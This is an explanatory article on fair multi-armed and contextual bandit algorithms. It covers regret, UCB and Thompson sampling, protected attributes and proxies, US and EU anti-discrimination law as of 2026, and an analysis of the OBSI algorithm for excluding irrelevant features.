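# Fair bandit algorithms: keeping irrelevant and protected features out of sequential decisions

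## How bandit algorithms decide and learn

A bandit algorithm makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results which choices work best. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. Medical trials were the original application, and websites now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements. When the decisions affect people's chances in life, an algorithm built only to maximise reward can treat some people badly. For example, it may reject applicants because of their sex, or rank a seller's goods far down the list after a few unlucky weeks. Research on fair bandit algorithms adds rules about what may influence a choice and how chances may be distributed, and works out how much those rules reduce the reward.

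The central difficulty is that the decision-maker never sees outcomes for the applicants it rejects. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after making the loan, and a recruiter finds out how a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this situation selective labels. A lender who stops lending to a group after three early defaults will never collect the evidence that could show those defaults were bad luck. So the lender has to divide its decisions between exploitation, choosing what looks best on the record so far, and exploration, choosing something less familiar to learn about it.

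How an algorithm makes that division can affect who gets a chance, even without a fairness rule. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared two résumé-screening algorithms on data from a Fortune 500 firm that was choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so that of two applicants with equal predictions it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of those the firm's recruiters interviewed, 4.2 per cent of the first algorithm's picks and 24.3 per cent of the second's. The share of interviewees who went on to be hired was 10 per cent for the recruiters, and an estimated 32 per cent for the first algorithm and 27 per cent for the second. The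 study had to estimate the algorithms' rates by inferring how uninterviewed applicants would have fared from the outcomes of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. The second algorithm gives no lasting guarantee to anyone, since the bonus for an unfamiliar kind of applicant shrinks as data on such applicants accumulates.

### Arms, contexts and policies

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard model, which has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, the algorithm chooses one arm $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. Each arm $a$ has a fixed mean reward $\mu(a)$, which is initially unknown.

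In many applications, the algorithm also receives features before it chooses, such as an applicant's income or a reader's location. These features are the context, $x_t$, and the mean reward depends on both arm and context, written $\mu(a \mid x)$. A policy is the rule that turns a context and the past record into a probability of choosing each arm. Some algorithms assign probability 1 to a single arm in each round. Fairness research needs the more general definition because many fairness rules restrict these probabilities.

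A person can enter the model either as the context for a decision or as one of the arms. A lender who considers applicants one at a time has two arms, "approve" and "reject", and the applicant's features are the context. A recruiter choosing one of five candidates to interview has five arms, one per candidate, each with its own features.

With many features the algorithm cannot learn a separate mean for every context, since most contexts never recur. A common remedy is to assume that expected reward is linear:

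$$\mu(a \mid x) = x \cdot \theta_a = x_1\theta_{a,1} + x_2\theta_{a,2} + \dots + x_d\theta_{a,d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\theta_a$ is a list of unknown coefficients for arm $a$. Suppose a lender scores income and past repayment from 0 to 1, and the coefficients for "approve" are 0.2 and 0.6. An applicant with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 then has an expected reward of 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64. The assumption lets the algorithm use one applicant's record to help estimate another's expected reward. It also gives each feature a visible weight, so a feature whose coefficient is zero for every arm has no effect on expected reward.

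### Regret

Some problems pay better than others whatever anyone does, so total reward is a poor measure of an algorithm. The usual measure is regret, the expected reward lost by comparison with a stated best policy. In the model without contexts that policy is to choose the best arm every time. If $\mu^*$ is the highest mean reward, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

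How fast regret grows matters most. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the algorithm keeps losing the same amount per round on average. If it grows more slowly, like $\sqrt{T}$ or $\log T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

With contexts, we can compare an algorithm with at least two natural benchmarks. One is the policy that picks the best arm for every context. The other is the best policy within a specified class, such as all short decision trees. Slivkins introduces the second to make hard problems tractable, but it suits fairness just as well, because a rule that forbids certain policies defines a class made up of the policies it allows.

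### Confidence intervals, UCB and Thompson sampling

An arm's average reward so far is only an estimate of its mean, and a confidence interval states how far off the estimate may be. If the algorithm has chosen arm $a$ a total of $n_t(a)$ times by round $t$, Slivkins uses the radius

$$r_t(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

and shows that with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$ every arm's true mean stays within this distance of its average in every round. Four times as many observations halve the radius.

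Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms choose the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence radius. An arm can score well because its past rewards were high or because the algorithm has rarely chosen it. Each time the algorithm chooses an arm, that arm's radius shrinks, so a poor arm's score soon falls towards its low average. For linear rewards, the LinUCB algorithm applies the same idea to the coefficients. It keeps a region that very probably contains the true $\theta$, calculates the highest reward that any point in the region would give each arm in the current context, and chooses the arm with the highest result.

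Thompson sampling starts instead from a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean and updates it after every reward. In each round, the algorithm draws one value at random from each arm's distribution and chooses the arm with the largest draw. An arm's chance of selection therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best arm. Thompson sampling spreads the selection probability across arms and narrows the spread as evidence comes in, while a UCB rule puts all of it on one arm, ties aside. Regret for both methods grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and only as $\log T$ when the gaps between the arms are fixed.

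### Three arms

The running example has three arms with mean rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and every reward is either 1 or 0. The arms might be three groups of applicants competing for an interview slot, or three video creators competing for a place on a screen.

Exploration matters even here. An algorithm that tries each arm once and then always picks the highest average can permanently abandon the best arm. The first arm, which is the best, fails on its only trial with probability 0.2, and at least one of the others succeeds with probability 0.84. When both happen, the first arm has an average of zero and some other arm has an average that will always stay above zero, so the algorithm never returns to the first arm. It therefore has about a 17 per cent chance of losing 0.2 per round for ever, and expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

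A UCB algorithm avoids the trap. Slivkins's analysis shows that, as long as the confidence intervals hold, the algorithm picks an arm only while the arm's shortfall from the best, $\Delta$, is at most twice its confidence radius. It therefore picks a worse arm at most about $8\log T/\Delta^2$ times. Both worse arms here have $\Delta = 0.2$, so the cap for each is $200\log T$, or roughly 2,760 choices over a million rounds. The first arm then gets at least 99.4 per cent of the rounds, and total regret is at most about 1,100, against a best possible reward of 800,000. Over a thousand rounds, however, the cap exceeds the number of rounds, so it provides no guarantee.

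By the ordinary standard, this is an excellent result. But Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) warn in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can achieve the best possible regret and still perform unacceptably on fairness. In the example, the second and third arms each succeed six times in ten but end up with almost no turns. They are also equally good, yet chance alone may give one many more turns than the other in the early rounds. Whether either outcome is unfair depends on which of several competing definitions of fairness one adopts.

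### Two kinds of cost

A fairness rule can reduce reward in two quite different ways. Let $V^*$ be the expected reward per round of the best policy of all, and $V_F$ that of the best policy that obeys the rule. The total shortfall from the best unrestricted policy then splits into two parts:

$$TV^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t) = T(V^* - V_F) + \left(TV_F - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)\right)$$

The difference $V^* - V_F$ is the permanent loss from fairness, which recurs in every round even if the decision-maker knows every mean reward exactly. The bracket at the end is the learning loss, the reward lost while the algorithm is still finding the best policy allowed to it. More data can reduce the average learning loss to zero, but it doesn't reduce the permanent loss.

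An extreme fairness rule for the three arms would be to choose one by lottery, with equal chances, in every round. The expected reward per round would then be 0.667 instead of 0.8, a permanent loss of 0.133. The rule fixes the policy completely, so there is nothing to learn. Over a million rounds, the lottery therefore has a regret of about 133,000 against the best unrestricted policy and zero against the best fair one. The UCB algorithm would have a regret of about *minus* 132,000 against the best fair policy, because it collects more reward by breaking the rule. Low regret against a fair benchmark is therefore a good result only if the algorithm kept to the rule.

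Papers differ in how they account for the permanent loss from fairness and the regret from learning. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, calculate the permanent loss separately and measure regret against the best fair policy. The phrase "price of fairness" also has more than one meaning. In *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback* (2026), which studies a repeated game where each of $m$ options must keep a probability of at least $\alpha/m$, it means the permanent loss, which is at most $\alpha(1 - 1/m)$ per round. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, use it for the extra regret from slower learning. Their rule lets one arm have a higher probability than another only if its expected reward is higher, so a decision-maker who knows the rewards can still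 choose the best arm every time, and there is no permanent loss. But the rule slows learning. With linear rewards, it raises the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee from the order of $\log T$ to the order of $\log^2 T$.

An algorithm that does well against one benchmark can also fail against another. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) considers an existing algorithm that discards weak arms and whose ordinary regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. When the benchmark is instead a rule that chooses each arm in proportion to its merit, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $T$, because a discarded arm loses its share of the choices in every later round.

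Restricting the features a policy may use can involve a trade-off. Slivkins observes that extra features tend to raise reward in the long run but may slow learning. The best known regret bound for LinUCB grows roughly as $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of rounds, so cutting a hundred features to twenty-five would halve the bound. Whether the cut increases total reward depends on how much the removed features would have helped predict reward and on how many rounds the policy runs.

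### Who has a claim to fairness

Zhang and Wang distinguish supply-side from demand-side fairness. The supply side consists of the options the algorithm chooses among, such as creators, sellers, advertisers and workers waiting for a job offer, who each have an interest in being chosen. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a video platform that promotes white creators more than minority creators, some of whom then leave for lack of exposure. The demand side consists of the people about whom or for whom the algorithm decides, such as users, patients and borrowers. In a drug trial, the arms are treatments, so fairness is owed only to the patients.

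Demand-side claims can also arise between people who differ only in when they arrived. Ordinary regret adds up rewards over all rounds, so better outcomes for later patients can offset a bad outcome for an early one. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) studies objectives that limit this offsetting by replacing the sum with a kind of average in which the worst-off round dominates. If two patients have expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.45, while the harmonic mean, one such average, is about 0.18.

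Fairness to arms does not guarantee fairness to the people described by contexts, or the reverse. A music service could give every artist an equal share of plays and still give women worse recommendations than men. It could also serve all its listeners equally well but never play most artists. In hiring and lending, an applicant is modeled as an arm when candidates compete for one slot, and as a context when they are considered one at a time. A rule written for arms protects applicants in the first case, but in the second it protects only the options "approve" and "reject".

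## Deciding which features a decision may use

When the model represents applicants as contexts, the most direct way to protect them is to control which of their features the policy can use. Someone has to list those features before the algorithm runs. Even a rule that similar applicants must get similar chances requires such a list because, as Xue and colleagues point out, the designer has to choose how to measure similarity for each application of the algorithm.

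We may want to exclude a feature from a decision because it has no effect on the outcome, because law or ethics forbids using it even though it predicts the outcome, or because it is a proxy for a forbidden feature. We can test only the first of these reasons using data alone.

### Irrelevant features

*Batched Online Contextual Sparse Bandits with Sequential Inclusion of Features* (Swiers, Prabanantham and Maher, 2024) gives the example of a hiring process that takes account of an applicant's clothing. A feature is irrelevant if its coefficient in the linear model is zero for every arm. A decision that depends on such a feature changes the applicant's chances without benefiting the employer. The algorithm has to learn from results which features are irrelevant.

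No amount of data can show that a coefficient is exactly zero. More observations only narrow the range of plausible values, so the decision-maker must choose how small an effect to ignore. Whether a feature is relevant also depends on what counts as reward. If a shop found that customers bought more from smartly dressed staff, clothing would predict sales, and any remaining objection to using it would have to be moral rather than statistical.

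### Protected attributes

A lender may find that married applicants repay more often, perhaps because a second earner can cover a missed payment. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids lenders from discriminating by marital status. It also covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. With better data, lenders could measure the difference in repayment more precisely, but they could not show that the ban is mistaken, because Congress was deciding how lenders ought to treat people.

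Unlike leaving out an irrelevant feature, this kind of exclusion can cause a permanent loss of reward.

### Proxies

A proxy is an allowed feature that carries information about a withheld one. If $S$ is the withheld attribute, an allowed feature $X_j$ is a proxy for it when, for some values $s$ and $x$,

$$P(S = s \mid X_j = x) \neq P(S = s)$$

A postcode is a proxy for ethnicity if, say, 30 per cent of all applicants belong to an ethnic minority but 70 per cent of those from that postcode do. Features can also be proxies in combination. For example, occupation and working hours may each reveal little about an applicant's sex but a good deal together.

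Almost every useful feature is a proxy by this definition, since income, education and work history all differ between groups. A more informative test is whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people with the same value of $S$. If it does, it carries information beyond $S$; otherwise it was useful only as a substitute for $S$. This test requires data on $S$, which the decision-maker may not have.

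Employers' use of criminal records in hiring is disputed. Conviction rates in the United States differ by race, so a record carries information about race, but a fraud conviction may also matter for a job handling money. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, published guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal histories. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the commission has voted to rescind that guidance.

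### How the reasons conflict

Suppose that marital status predicts repayment, and that the lender also knows whether an applicant shares a phone contract with someone else. Sharing a contract does not help to predict repayment once marital status is known, so a test for irrelevance would remove it. But if the lender first withholds marital status because its use is banned, the same test would keep the shared contract, which now helps to predict repayment as a proxy for marital status.

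An analyst needs to know people's race to learn whether it affects an outcome, or whether a postcode predicts anything beyond race, so an organisation that refuses to collect this information has to guess. Removing every proxy can also remove relevant features, since a good repayment record may be both the best predictor available and more common in one group than another.

### Treatment and effects in US law

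US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender gives married applicants extra points. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the employer had required a high-school diploma, and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Withholding an attribute from a policy helps to answer a charge of disparate treatment but is no defence to a charge of disparate impact, which concerns the policy's results.

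In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give up disparate-impact enforcement as far as possible. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one has had different consequences for credit and employment.

From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allowed liability for disparate impact under an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lenders may generally consider any information they have obtained, provided they do not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. A neutral criterion breaks the rule only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic,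 so a lender who picks a proxy to help a group is also at risk. Age is the only prohibited basis that a statistical credit-scoring system may use as a variable, and it must not count against an elderly applicant.

A test of intention is hard to apply to an algorithm that learns. A bandit can come to rely on a postcode because it predicts repayment, even if nobody planned this. If the lender discovers this in an audit and leaves the policy unchanged, a court might or might not find that the lender is now using the proxy intentionally. Opponents of the CFPB rule argued that disparate-impact claims are especially important for automated credit models because intention is so hard to prove.

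The legal dispute is over whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB relies on the Act's text, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics and does not explicitly mention effects. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under other statutes with similar wording, and that a 1976 Senate report left courts and agencies free to consider effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Two advocacy groups and the firms BLDS and SolasAI are challenging the rule in federal court (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The rule therefore remains in force as of December 2026. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair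 Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and some state laws also allow them.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still covers disparate impact in employment, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses. But on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend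 Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

More changes may follow. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on employee selection. Withdrawal would remove the legal protection employers gain by validating a test under the guidelines, but not their liability under the statute. The Supreme Court is also due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect employment.

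### Sensitive data in EU law

European data-protection law tightly restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A developer who wants to check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority therefore needs a legal basis for using data on ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act originally gave that basis only to providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed, and only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness.

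The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
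- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not suffice.

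Article 4a extends the permission, on the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It singles out cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a bandit. The extension permits testing for bias but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems do have to look for bias in their data, but for systems in the recruitment and credit categories these duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

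### The argument over unawareness

Fairness through unawareness is the position that a policy is fair with respect to an attribute as long as it does not use that attribute. If $\pi(a \mid x, s)$ is the probability of choosing arm $a$ for a person with allowed features $x$ and protected attribute $s$, the policy must satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid x, s) = \pi(a \mid x, s') \quad \text{for all } a, x, s, s'$$

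A strict version keeps the attribute out of the organisation's records. A weaker version withholds it from the policy at decision time but lets analysts use it for estimation or audits.

The main moral argument is that everyone should face the same rule, whatever their race or sex. FindLaw reports that EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas describes the agency's aim as "colorblind equality". Supporters add that liability for unequal results pushes institutions to count people by race to balance the totals. Opponents told the CFPB that it had offered no example of a lender doing so. Still, someone who believes that using race is wrong in itself need not be moved by evidence about results.

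Unawareness also appeals to organisations worried about being sued. Heriot argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* that almost every real job qualification has an unequal effect on some group. If she is right, employers cannot avoid legal risk by looking for neutral criteria with equal effects, but those that never see race can at least say they did not act on it. That protection is incomplete as long as private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims.

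Privacy is another reason not to hold the data. A database of applicants' ethnicity or health can leak, or be used later for a purpose the applicants never agreed to. When the EU was considering Article 4a, its data-protection authorities recommended that any use of sensitive data to correct bias remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, as National Law Review reports.

Unawareness can fail because a policy that never sees race can still reproduce much of the effect of using it by learning from proxies, features that carry the same information. Former EEOC Chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that automated tools built on unrepresentative data can shut out qualified workers on the basis of race, sex or disability. She defends disparate-impact law because it tests whether a screening device measures what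 the job requires. This test is close to the statistical test for relevance, but the law applies it to features with unequal effects, where a useless feature does the most harm.

Critics also object that nobody can measure a disparity without recording the attribute. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one vendor. It judged each position separately by the standards of Title VII and found that about 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group. Earlier research had pooled all of a vendor's data and found little adverse impact. Pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose the same people apply for two jobs, and one accepts 20 per cent of Black applicants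 and 40 per cent of white applicants while the other does the reverse. The combined rate is then 30 per cent for both groups. The findings do not show that the algorithms used race or that the employers lacked a justification, but without data on race nobody could have detected the disparities that raise those questions.

The EEOC is divided over such data. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the reports in which employers and unions break down their workforce or membership by race and sex. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting the data to detect disparate impact, and Lucas replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion. The commission voted two to one to publish the proposal, and the reports remain mandatory until it issues a final rule.

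The objection about measurement works only against strict unawareness. A lender can withhold race from its policy and still keep it in a separate file for audits. Regulation B lets lenders collect protected information for a self-test, although they may not consider it when judging creditworthiness, and Article 4a allows similar checks in the EU. Using the attribute to estimate a model's coefficients is harder to justify, since Regulation B's exception covers self-tests and Article 4a covers only detecting and correcting bias. The objection about proxies applies to both versions of unawareness, because the policy receives the same features either way.

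### Sorting a feature list

The order in which a decision-maker applies the three grounds matters, because removing one feature can change what the others predict. A workable procedure is:

1. Withhold every feature that law or the organisation's own ethics bars, after checking for exceptions. Decide whether to keep a separate copy for audits.
2. Test the remaining features, singly and together, for information about the barred ones. Where a feature is a proxy, check whether it predicts the outcome among people with the same protected attributes, and whether a less revealing measure would do as well.
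3. Leave out features with no detectable effect on the outcome given the others that remain, but keep recording them in case later data show an effect.
4. Repeat the tests for proxies and relevance whenever the list changes or substantial new data arrive.

The table applies this to an unsecured personal loan from a US lender with a statistical scoring system. The findings are invented for illustration.

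| Feature | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Prohibited basis | Withhold; keep separately for self-tests |
| Age | Prohibited basis, with an exception for sound scoring systems | Use only if it never counts against an elderly applicant |
| Past repayment | Predicts repayment among people of the same race, sex and marital status | Use |
| Shared phone contract | Predicts repayment only by indicating marital status | Remove |
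| Postcode | Indicates race, but also reflects local job losses | Replace with the local unemployment rate and test again |
| Day the application arrived | No detectable effect | Leave out of decisions; keep recording |

The postcode is the hardest of the six to decide. Replacing it with local unemployment could introduce another proxy, since unemployment may also differ by race, though it has a clearer connection to repayment. Under the current Regulation B, the lender could lawfully use either measure if it did not intend to discriminate. For a mortgage, the same choice could still lead to a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

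## Keeping irrelevant features out while still learning which they are

Suppose an employment service uses a bandit algorithm to assign each job-seeker to one of five training courses, and the reward measures how well the person does at work afterwards. The service records twenty features of each person. Ten of them, such as the day of the week the person registered, have no effect on the reward for any course, but nobody knows which ten. If the service withheld all twenty, the algorithm couldn't match people to courses, so it needs a rule for features whose relevance is still uncertain.

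Ordinary Thompson sampling uses every feature from the first round, scoring each course with randomly drawn coefficients. Before any results arrive, the coefficient it draws for registration day is typically as large as the one for schooling. Even with only two courses, swapping a person's ten irrelevant features for someone else's would change the choice about one time in three. The gaps between the two courses' scores before and after the swap have a correlation of about 0.5, and two normal variables with that correlation have opposite signs a third of the time.

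Results correct this slowly. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, the standard error of a coefficient is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards and $n$ is the number of people who have taken that course. With $\sigma = 10$ and 100 people per course, the standard error is 1. If the real coefficients are also about 1, the estimate for registration day can be about as large as the estimate for schooling.

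While the algorithm is still learning which features are irrelevant, two people with the same schooling and work history can end up on different courses because one registered on a Tuesday. The service also does worse, since noise in the scores sometimes places a worse course above a better one. Leaving out an irrelevant feature doesn't permanently reduce reward, so the difficulty is limited to the learning period.

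Features have one advantage over arms because an algorithm can record and analyse a feature for everyone without letting it influence any choice, but can learn about an arm only by choosing it.

### Online Batched Sequential Inclusion

Swiers and colleagues use this advantage in an algorithm called Online Batched Sequential Inclusion (OBSI). This version of Thompson sampling starts by excluding every feature from its choices and admits a feature only when the evidence that it has an effect is strong enough. Rewards arrive in batches, as they might in a clinical trial or a marketing campaign. The algorithm has four steps.

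1. **Update the estimates.** For each arm $A$, the algorithm runs a regression on all the features, using the completed rounds in which it chose that arm:

$$B_A = I + \sum_{\tau:\,A_\tau = A} x_\tau x_\tau^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_A = B_A^{-1}\sum_{\tau:\,A_\tau = A} x_\tau r_\tau$$

   The posterior distribution for the arm's coefficients is normal, with mean $\hat\theta_A$ and covariance $v^2B_A^{-1}$, where the designer sets $v$.

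2. **Test each feature.** Feature $i$ passes if

$$\frac{\sum_A |\hat\theta_{A,i}|}{\sqrt{\sum_A \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{A,i})}} > \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$$

   Here $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $\alpha$, which is 1.645 for $\alpha = 0.95$.

3. **Draw coefficients and zero some of them.** The algorithm draws a set of coefficients for each arm from the posterior, as in ordinary Thompson sampling. It then sets the coefficient of every feature that failed the test to zero, for all arms.

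4. **Choose.** It picks the arm with the highest score under the remaining coefficients.

OBSI keeps the excluded features in the regression but doesn't use them to make the choice. The test also uses the latest estimates, so a feature that passed by luck can drop out later.

In the first batch every estimate is zero, so no feature passes the test and all the arms tie. Swiers and colleagues do not specify how to break the tie. If ties always went to the first arm, the algorithm would collect no data on the others. Their variances would stay large and keep the test statistic small, and the algorithm could continue choosing the first arm indefinitely. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

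### Fairness regret and the experiment

To measure how much irrelevant features still affect choices, Swiers and colleagues define a "fairness regret". At each batch they draw one set of relevant features and two independent sets of irrelevant ones, which makes two imaginary people who differ only in features that should not count. They estimate the probability that the algorithm would choose different arms for these two people, and add up the probabilities over the $M$ batches:

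$$\text{Fairness regret} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} P\left(A^{(1)}_{t_i} \neq A^{(2)}_{t_i}\right)$$

This is a sum of flip probabilities, and its ideal value is zero. Other papers use the same name for a different quantity, the distance from merit-based shares. The flip probability makes sense only if the algorithm uses the same random draws for both people, because Thompson sampling with fresh draws can choose different arms even for identical people. The experiment evidently used the same draws, since an oracle without access to the irrelevant features scored exactly zero.

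The experiment used synthetic data with five arms and 20 independent features, ten relevant and ten irrelevant. Each run had 20,000 rounds in 40 batches of 500, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. Each relevant coefficient came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward noise had a standard deviation of 10. Ordinary regret is measured against the best arm for each context. The Lasso and MCP algorithms use regression methods that can set coefficients to zero, and always choose the arm that looks best.

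| Algorithm | Regret | Fairness regret | Average flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: Thompson sampling on relevant features only | 7.8 | 0.00 | 0% |
| OBSI | 9.8 | 2.70 | 7% |
| Lasso | 10.8 | 5.70 | 14% |
| MCP | 12.0 | 7.94 | 20% |
| Thompson sampling on all features | 12.7 | 8.11 | 20% |

The last column is the fairness regret divided by the 40 batches. At that rate, the irrelevant features could have changed about 1,350 choices over all 20,000 rounds under OBSI and about 4,060 under ordinary Thompson sampling.

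OBSI also closed about 60 per cent of the gap in ordinary regret between Thompson sampling and the oracle, and took about 18 seconds to run, compared with 103 for Lasso and 168 for MCP. The regret figures cannot be totals over all the rounds, because choosing at random with these settings adds about 3.6 to the regret per round, so the first batch alone would add about 1,800. They are probably the average regret per round in each batch, summed over the batches, which would not affect the ranking of the algorithms.

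### How easily noise passes the test

OBSI's inclusion test is much more lenient than its cut-off suggests. Take an irrelevant feature and suppose that its estimated coefficient in each of $K$ arms is normal with mean zero and the same, correctly calculated, standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The average absolute value of such an estimate is $\sigma_i\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma_i$. The top of the test statistic therefore averages $K\sigma_i\sqrt{2/\pi}$, while the bottom is $\sigma_i\sqrt{K}$, so the mean of the statistic is

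$$\frac{K\sigma_i\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma_i\sqrt{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi}}$$

With five arms the mean is 1.78, above the nominal 95 per cent cut-off of 1.645. An irrelevant feature passes about 56 per cent of the time.

For example, suppose the estimates for registration day on the five courses are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.6. None is more than 1.4 standard errors from zero, so there is little sign of an effect. But the absolute values add up to 2.6 and the denominator is 1.34, so the statistic is 1.94 and the feature passes. The cut-off would be right for a sum in which positive and negative errors could cancel, which absolute values never do. The problem grows with the number of arms. For a feature with no effect, the statistic's mean is 2.5 with ten arms and 3.6 with twenty.

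The test is stricter when the arms have unequal amounts of data. If the algorithm has rarely chosen one arm, that arm's variance dominates the statistic's denominator and the mean falls, to 0.80 in the extreme case. But if the designer sets $v$ below the true noise level, the calculated variances are too small and even more noise passes the test.

With five equally used arms, a cut-off of about 2.85 ($\alpha \approx 0.998$) would let through only 5 per cent of irrelevant features in any one test, but it would also delay the relevant ones. The table shows the calculated pass rates under the experiment's settings if each arm received 100 people per batch.

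| Cut-off | Irrelevant features passing | Relevant features passing after one batch | Relevant features passing after four batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 56% | 85% | 98% |
| 2.85 | 5% | 33% | 79% |

Swiers and colleagues varied $\alpha$ but do not report which value produced their main results. Fairness regret fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, while ordinary regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The two measures have to be read together, because a very strict test would admit no features and turn the algorithm into a lottery, with perfect fairness regret but no ability to match people to courses.

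### What the experiment did not test

Real features are rarely independent. A correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the variance of each estimated coefficient about five times as large, so the algorithm needs about five times as much data to detect an effect of the same size. Both features can fail the test even when together they clearly predict the reward. The test can also miss nonlinear effects. If a course works best for people with moderate experience and equally badly for novices and veterans, experience may have a linear coefficient of zero, and OBSI would tend to exclude it.

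The algorithm also treats a feature as irrelevant only if it has no effect in any arm. A feature that matters for one course is therefore admitted for all five, along with meaningless estimates for the other four. A feature with the same effect in every arm is admitted too. If schooling raised everyone's results by the same amount on every course, it would pass the test because it predicts the reward, but it should never change which course is best. Errors in its five estimated coefficients would still change some choices. A test of whether coefficients *differ* between arms would be better at keeping such features out.

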